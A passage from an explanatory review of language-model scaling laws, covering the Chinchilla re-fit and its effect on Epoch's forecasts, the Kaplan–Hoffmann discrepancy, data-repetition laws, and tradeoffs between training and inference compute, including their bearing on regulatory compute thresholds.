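The effect on dates is smaller. At Epoch's midpoint of 21,000 tokens, the requirement falls from about 6 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch's five-sevenths adjustment then reduces the gap to a factor of about 45. At the middle of Epoch's assumptions, spending and algorithms together add about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year before any limits apply, and better hardware adds more. A typical arrival date would therefore be less than three years earlier. Convergence Analysis also found that the correction shortens the model's timelines.

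Epoch's simulation allowed for errors of this size in β, since it drew each exponent from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising β by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.33, cuts the requirement in the example by a factor of over 300, more than the re-fit does. Epoch allowed for far too little error in B, whose new value is 67 standard deviations above the old one. It also drew B and β independently, although in a real fit they rise and fall together, so many of its simulated laws would not have matched the original training runs. The simulated range of requirements was wide enough to include the corrected answer, but its centre was too high.

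The replication came out a month after Epoch last changed the model, so the published forecast still uses the old coefficients. In their summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that many earlier results, including Epoch's own, might need revising. Others had used the same coefficients to weigh training costs against inference costs, to estimate carbon footprints, and to argue that developers were running out of data.

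### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Under Hoffmann's rule, both grow by a factor of about 3.2. Villalobos's review credited the change to better training settings and larger experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues had similarly pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse than they were, and that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

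Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table grows more slowly than the rest of the network, so leaving it out barely changes a large model's parameter count but greatly reduces a small one's. Embeddings make up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters, but under 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Leaving them out makes the best model size seem to start lower and grow faster as compute increases.

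To test this, Pearce and Song generated artificial results from the Chinchilla law for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's coefficients and 0.78 with Epoch's, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's training schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted that it would fall.

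The simulation is strong evidence that counting matters. The test of training schedules is weaker, because the largest model had only 4.6 million parameters. According to *(Mis)Fitting*, Porian and colleagues (2024) also blamed the counting but found that learning-rate warm-up, learning-rate decay and other training settings contributed too. The review's explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives that explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to unfinished training runs.

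Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments help explain why this counting error mattered when the 15% discrepancy in Hoffmann's paper didn't. If every count is off by the same percentage, the fitted value of A changes to compensate and the exponents stay the same. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorts the counts for small models more than for large ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters began to change with compute.

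### Fitting as a source of error

Others could have caught the early stopping sooner if Hoffmann and colleagues had released their data and code. *(Mis)Fitting* found that only 19 of 51 papers on scaling shared their analysis code, and 17 shared results or trained models. About half of the 51 don't explain how they fitted their curves.

The choice of training runs can also determine the ratio of tokens to parameters that a fit gives as optimal. The survey fitted the Chinchilla formula twice, once to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and once to runs with at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOP, the first fit gave an optimum below 18 and the second gave one above 22.

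Czech and colleagues argue that the second of Hoffmann's methods, which had seemed the safe choice after Epoch's replication, also has a fault. Developers including Meta and DeepSeek have used this method, and it doesn't need a delicate optimiser. It fits a parabola to the curve of loss against model size at a fixed compute budget, but that curve is only approximately a parabola and is lopsided unless α and β are equal. The lowest point of the fitted parabola therefore lies slightly to one side of the real optimum. When Czech and colleagues applied the method to noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla law, they recovered the right exponent, but the estimated optimum was off by the same percentage at every budget.

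On that data the error is small, at 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the optimal size and about 4% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times that size. The error grows if the tested sizes aren't centred on the optimum, which nobody knows in advance. If the centre drifts relative to the optimum as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong as well.

Czech and colleagues then recovered Meta's data for Llama 3 from a figure, much as Epoch had done with Chinchilla. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the second method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the third. If the third is right, following the second would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Lopsidedness explains little of this, since the waste was only 0.2% in simulated Llama 3 data with off-centre sampling. Most of the waste seems to come from the runs Meta chose, and it nearly disappears when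 Czech and colleagues filter out badly centred points and budgets with too little curvature.

They recommend the third method, provided it is fitted properly. Near the best fit, A and B can change a great deal with almost no effect on the error, while small changes in α and β have large effects. An optimiser can therefore find α and β but stop before it has found A and B, much as Hoffmann's stopped early. But for any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B exactly, so the optimiser has to search over only two numbers instead of five. This makes early stopping much less of a danger.

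People who use older fitting methods still risk a bad fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the optimiser left two of the four coefficients in Kaplan's formula at their starting values in 183 of 900 fits.

### Which formulas people use

Kaplan's formula has also predicted less well than Chinchilla's. In the same 2026 experiments, each formula was fitted to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used to predict the loss of runs with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%.

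Kaplan's formula includes an idea that may be worth keeping, an interaction between model size and data. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines such an interaction with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large set of runs, this cut the error by about two-thirds when predicting larger models and by more than half when predicting longer training. For the most distant predictions, the two forms had similar errors, 2.3 and 2.5, but the new form did far better when fitted to only a narrow selection of runs.

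Most researchers have kept the Chinchilla formula and added to it. Czech and colleagues list extensions for numerical precision, data quality, data mixtures, pruning, choice of optimiser and several other factors. They also list a few alternatives, including Kaplan's formula and some that AI agents discovered. Neither list includes M4 or BNSL, the two formulas that Villalobos recommended.

*(Mis)Fitting* includes the papers that introduced M4 and BNSL, and later researchers, including Lee and colleagues, have used both as baselines. But in their original forms, each takes one input at a time, so developers can't use them to decide how to divide a budget between parameters and data. Villalobos's two-input version of M4 could in principle be used for this, but the Chinchilla formula already was, and it had five coefficients and was associated with a well-known model.

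## Repeated data and inference compute, 2023 to 2026

The Chinchilla law treats every training token as new, and it accounts for the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. These simplifications mattered little when developers had more text than they had the compute to train on and mostly used a model's first answer, but they matter more now.

### The forecast that text would run out

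In November 2022, shortly before his review, Villalobos used the law to forecast a shortage of text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected dataset sizes in two ways, from past growth and from the number of tokens a compute-optimal model would need, and compared both with the supply of text. In both projections, the median date for using up high-quality text was 2024. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

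In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the median to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They raised the estimated supply from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Carefully filtered web pages had been found to train better models than curated collections of books and papers. That finding multiplied the estimate by five, and evidence that developers could reuse text multiplied it by another two to five.

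The first forecast was right in the narrow sense that Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's initial estimate of the entire supply of high-quality text. Developers continued past that limit because the estimate had left out most of the usable text.

The revised forecast remains unresolved because its window began only this year and the developers of some of the largest models don't publish their dataset sizes. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still lists data availability as a potential challenge to scaling. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if data ran out, a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could still make progress by enlarging the model, gaining the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before reaching a plateau.

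### How much a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, supplied the evidence on reuse. They kept the Chinchilla law but replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U × [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Each repeat adds a little less than the one before. With 100 billion unique tokens:

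- Four passes (R = 3) are worth 373 billion new tokens, or 93% of the 400 billion processed.
- Forty passes (R = 39) are worth about 1.5 trillion, or 38% of the 4 trillion processed. No number of passes can take the total above 1.64 trillion.

Under this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they do become harmful, because the model starts to overfit, learning its training text too closely and predicting new text worse. They count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty:

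L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty rises with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. With one extra constant, P, it explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeats, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four constants, in which each repeat adds a larger penalty than the last, explained 99%.

They also trained the model that each law predicts will perform best for a given budget. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The three middle columns, calculated from the four-constant fit, show how much each source adds to the loss.

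| Advice followed | Parameters | Passes | Limited size | Limited data | Overfitting | Measured perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 0.7 billion | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 17.7 |

Following the new law also gave better results at two smaller compute budgets, though by smaller margins. With half the compute and the same text, the model trained according to the Chinchilla recommendation had reached 18.9, so doubling the compute under that recommendation produced a worse model.

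Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice on size, favouring smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this to another fitting problem. Muennighoff's team took its basic Chinchilla coefficients from Hoffmann's data instead of its own runs, and those coefficients explained only 71% of the variation even among runs without repeats. The team's full law also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data. This discount absorbed much of the error, which made large models look wasteful. With coefficients fitted to the team's own runs, the discount nearly disappears and the same law favours larger models.

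Developers can also reduce the penalty itself by raising weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The stronger setting gives a higher loss when every token is new, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling compute from 5 × 10^18 FLOP raised perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1 under the usual setting but lowered it from 21.7 to 20.3 under the stronger one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had already found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026) that the best weight decay for scarce data can be an order of magnitude above standard practice.

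Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly by finding how much new text would have given the same loss. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, or between five and six at Chinchilla's D/N of 20 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, an outcome the effective-data formula can't represent.

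They also explain why reports conflict on how model size affects the best number of passes over the training text. With the text held fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the text's subject area affects the best number of repeats more than model size does.

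These experiments were small. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to about a billion parameters and at most 16 passes, and Chai and Xiong's main grid stops at 361 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues went up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, still far below the largest training runs. P also differs between studies, at 0.023 on Lovelace's data and 0.003 on Muennighoff's. In the earlier example of a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, four passes would add at most about 0.01 to the loss under either value, while forty would add between 0.2 and 1.8.

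This dispute has a fairly small effect on Epoch's forecast because Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain from repeated data at a factor of five. The effective-data formula reaches that cap after about five and a half passes over the data, while Chai and Xiong's measurements imply a gain of a little over three for the same number of passes. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, using the lower figure would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

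### Smaller models trained for longer

Developers also use up text faster than they would if they followed the Chinchilla law, because running a model takes compute too. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP once. Running it takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as people use it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) included this inference compute in the calculation and found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for training alone.

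Epoch's re-fitted coefficients imply that a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but the smaller model would save that much at inference after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need 29 trillion training tokens and five times the training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss.

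Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training text would run out a year sooner if developers of the largest models settled on five times the Chinchilla ratio.

*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), by Ege Erdil of Epoch, extended the argument and concluded that a laboratory should use roughly comparable amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference, and can offset a tenfold cut in either with a tenfold increase in the other. Moving to 10 units of each gives the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. The argument depends on how freely developers can make that tradeoff.

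### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (July 2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other. They looked at several techniques, including training smaller models for longer, pruning unneeded weights, searching through possible moves in a game, and making repeated attempts at a problem. Each technique can typically reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude, while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Combining techniques can increase the savings to two or three orders of magnitude.

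The quarter-size Chinchilla fits this description. It uses 0.6 orders of magnitude less inference compute in exchange for 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute. The technique has a limit because a model with fewer than 11 billion parameters can't match Chinchilla's loss, however much data it is trained on.

A difference of two or three orders of magnitude matters a lot to a forecaster. In the earlier example of a model writing a scientific paper, the estimated training requirement is 2 × 10^29 FLOP with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. If the full exchange of inference compute for training compute were available for that task, the requirement would fall to between 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody has shown that it is, but the Direct Approach has no input for inference compute, so its estimate can't account for the possibility.

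Inference compute can replace much more training compute when answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could then replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, through repeated sampling. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and is nearly certain to succeed at least once in ten thousand. An automatic check can then pick out the correct answer. Without one, the developer has no way to tell which answer is right, and choosing the most common answer fails if a particular wrong answer appears more often.

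This technique takes two orders of magnitude more inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute it saves. That is a worse tradeoff than the other techniques, and it suits rare, valuable problems better than everyday use. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^26, and the model makes a million attempts at each problem, using 10^14 FLOP per attempt. Each problem then takes 10^20 FLOP, so inference uses up the training savings after about a million problems. A mathematician might accept that limit, but a popular chatbot would receive a million questions very quickly.

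Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have solutions that are so easy to check. That now looks too pessimistic, mainly because of software. Programmers can run tests automatically, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Computers can also check mathematical proofs written in languages such as Lean. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, spending up to three days on a problem. By late 2026 AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of long-open conjectures.

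These results don't confirm the estimated trade of six orders of magnitude for three. Developers now also train models on answers that have passed a check, so part of the benefit of easy checking comes from training. A check covers only what someone has specified, so a program can pass every test and still be insecure or do something the customer didn't want. More valuable work is easy to check than Villalobos and Atkinson expected, but much of software development still depends on judgments that no test captures.

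### Training compute as a measure of ability

Regulators have used training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling undermines such thresholds, because a model below the threshold may match one above it if given enough inference compute, and the same model's abilities can vary with a user's inference budget.

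Ord also separates inference compute spent on users' requests from inference compute that a laboratory spends to produce training material. Spending it on requests makes each use of the new ability expensive, which would limit how widely the first very capable systems could spread. Training on the material a laboratory produces could put the ability into the weights, making later uses cheap.

How much this weakens a threshold depends on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need somewhat more than ten times as much inference compute to perform as well. If replacing one order of magnitude of training compute took 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, for example, the model would need about 25 times as much. That is too expensive for most everyday requests,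 but Ord's objection still applies to users who can afford it for an important task.

Comparing existing language models is a poor way to measure the rate at which training compute replaces inference compute. Models with more training compute tend to be newer, with better data and more training on long reasoning, and any of these could change how many tokens a model needs. Andy Jones ran a more controlled experiment in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using one method to train agents of many sizes to play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the inference compute. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so this rate may not hold for language models. A similar experiment on them would have to vary training compute and inference budgets separately while keeping the data and training method the same.
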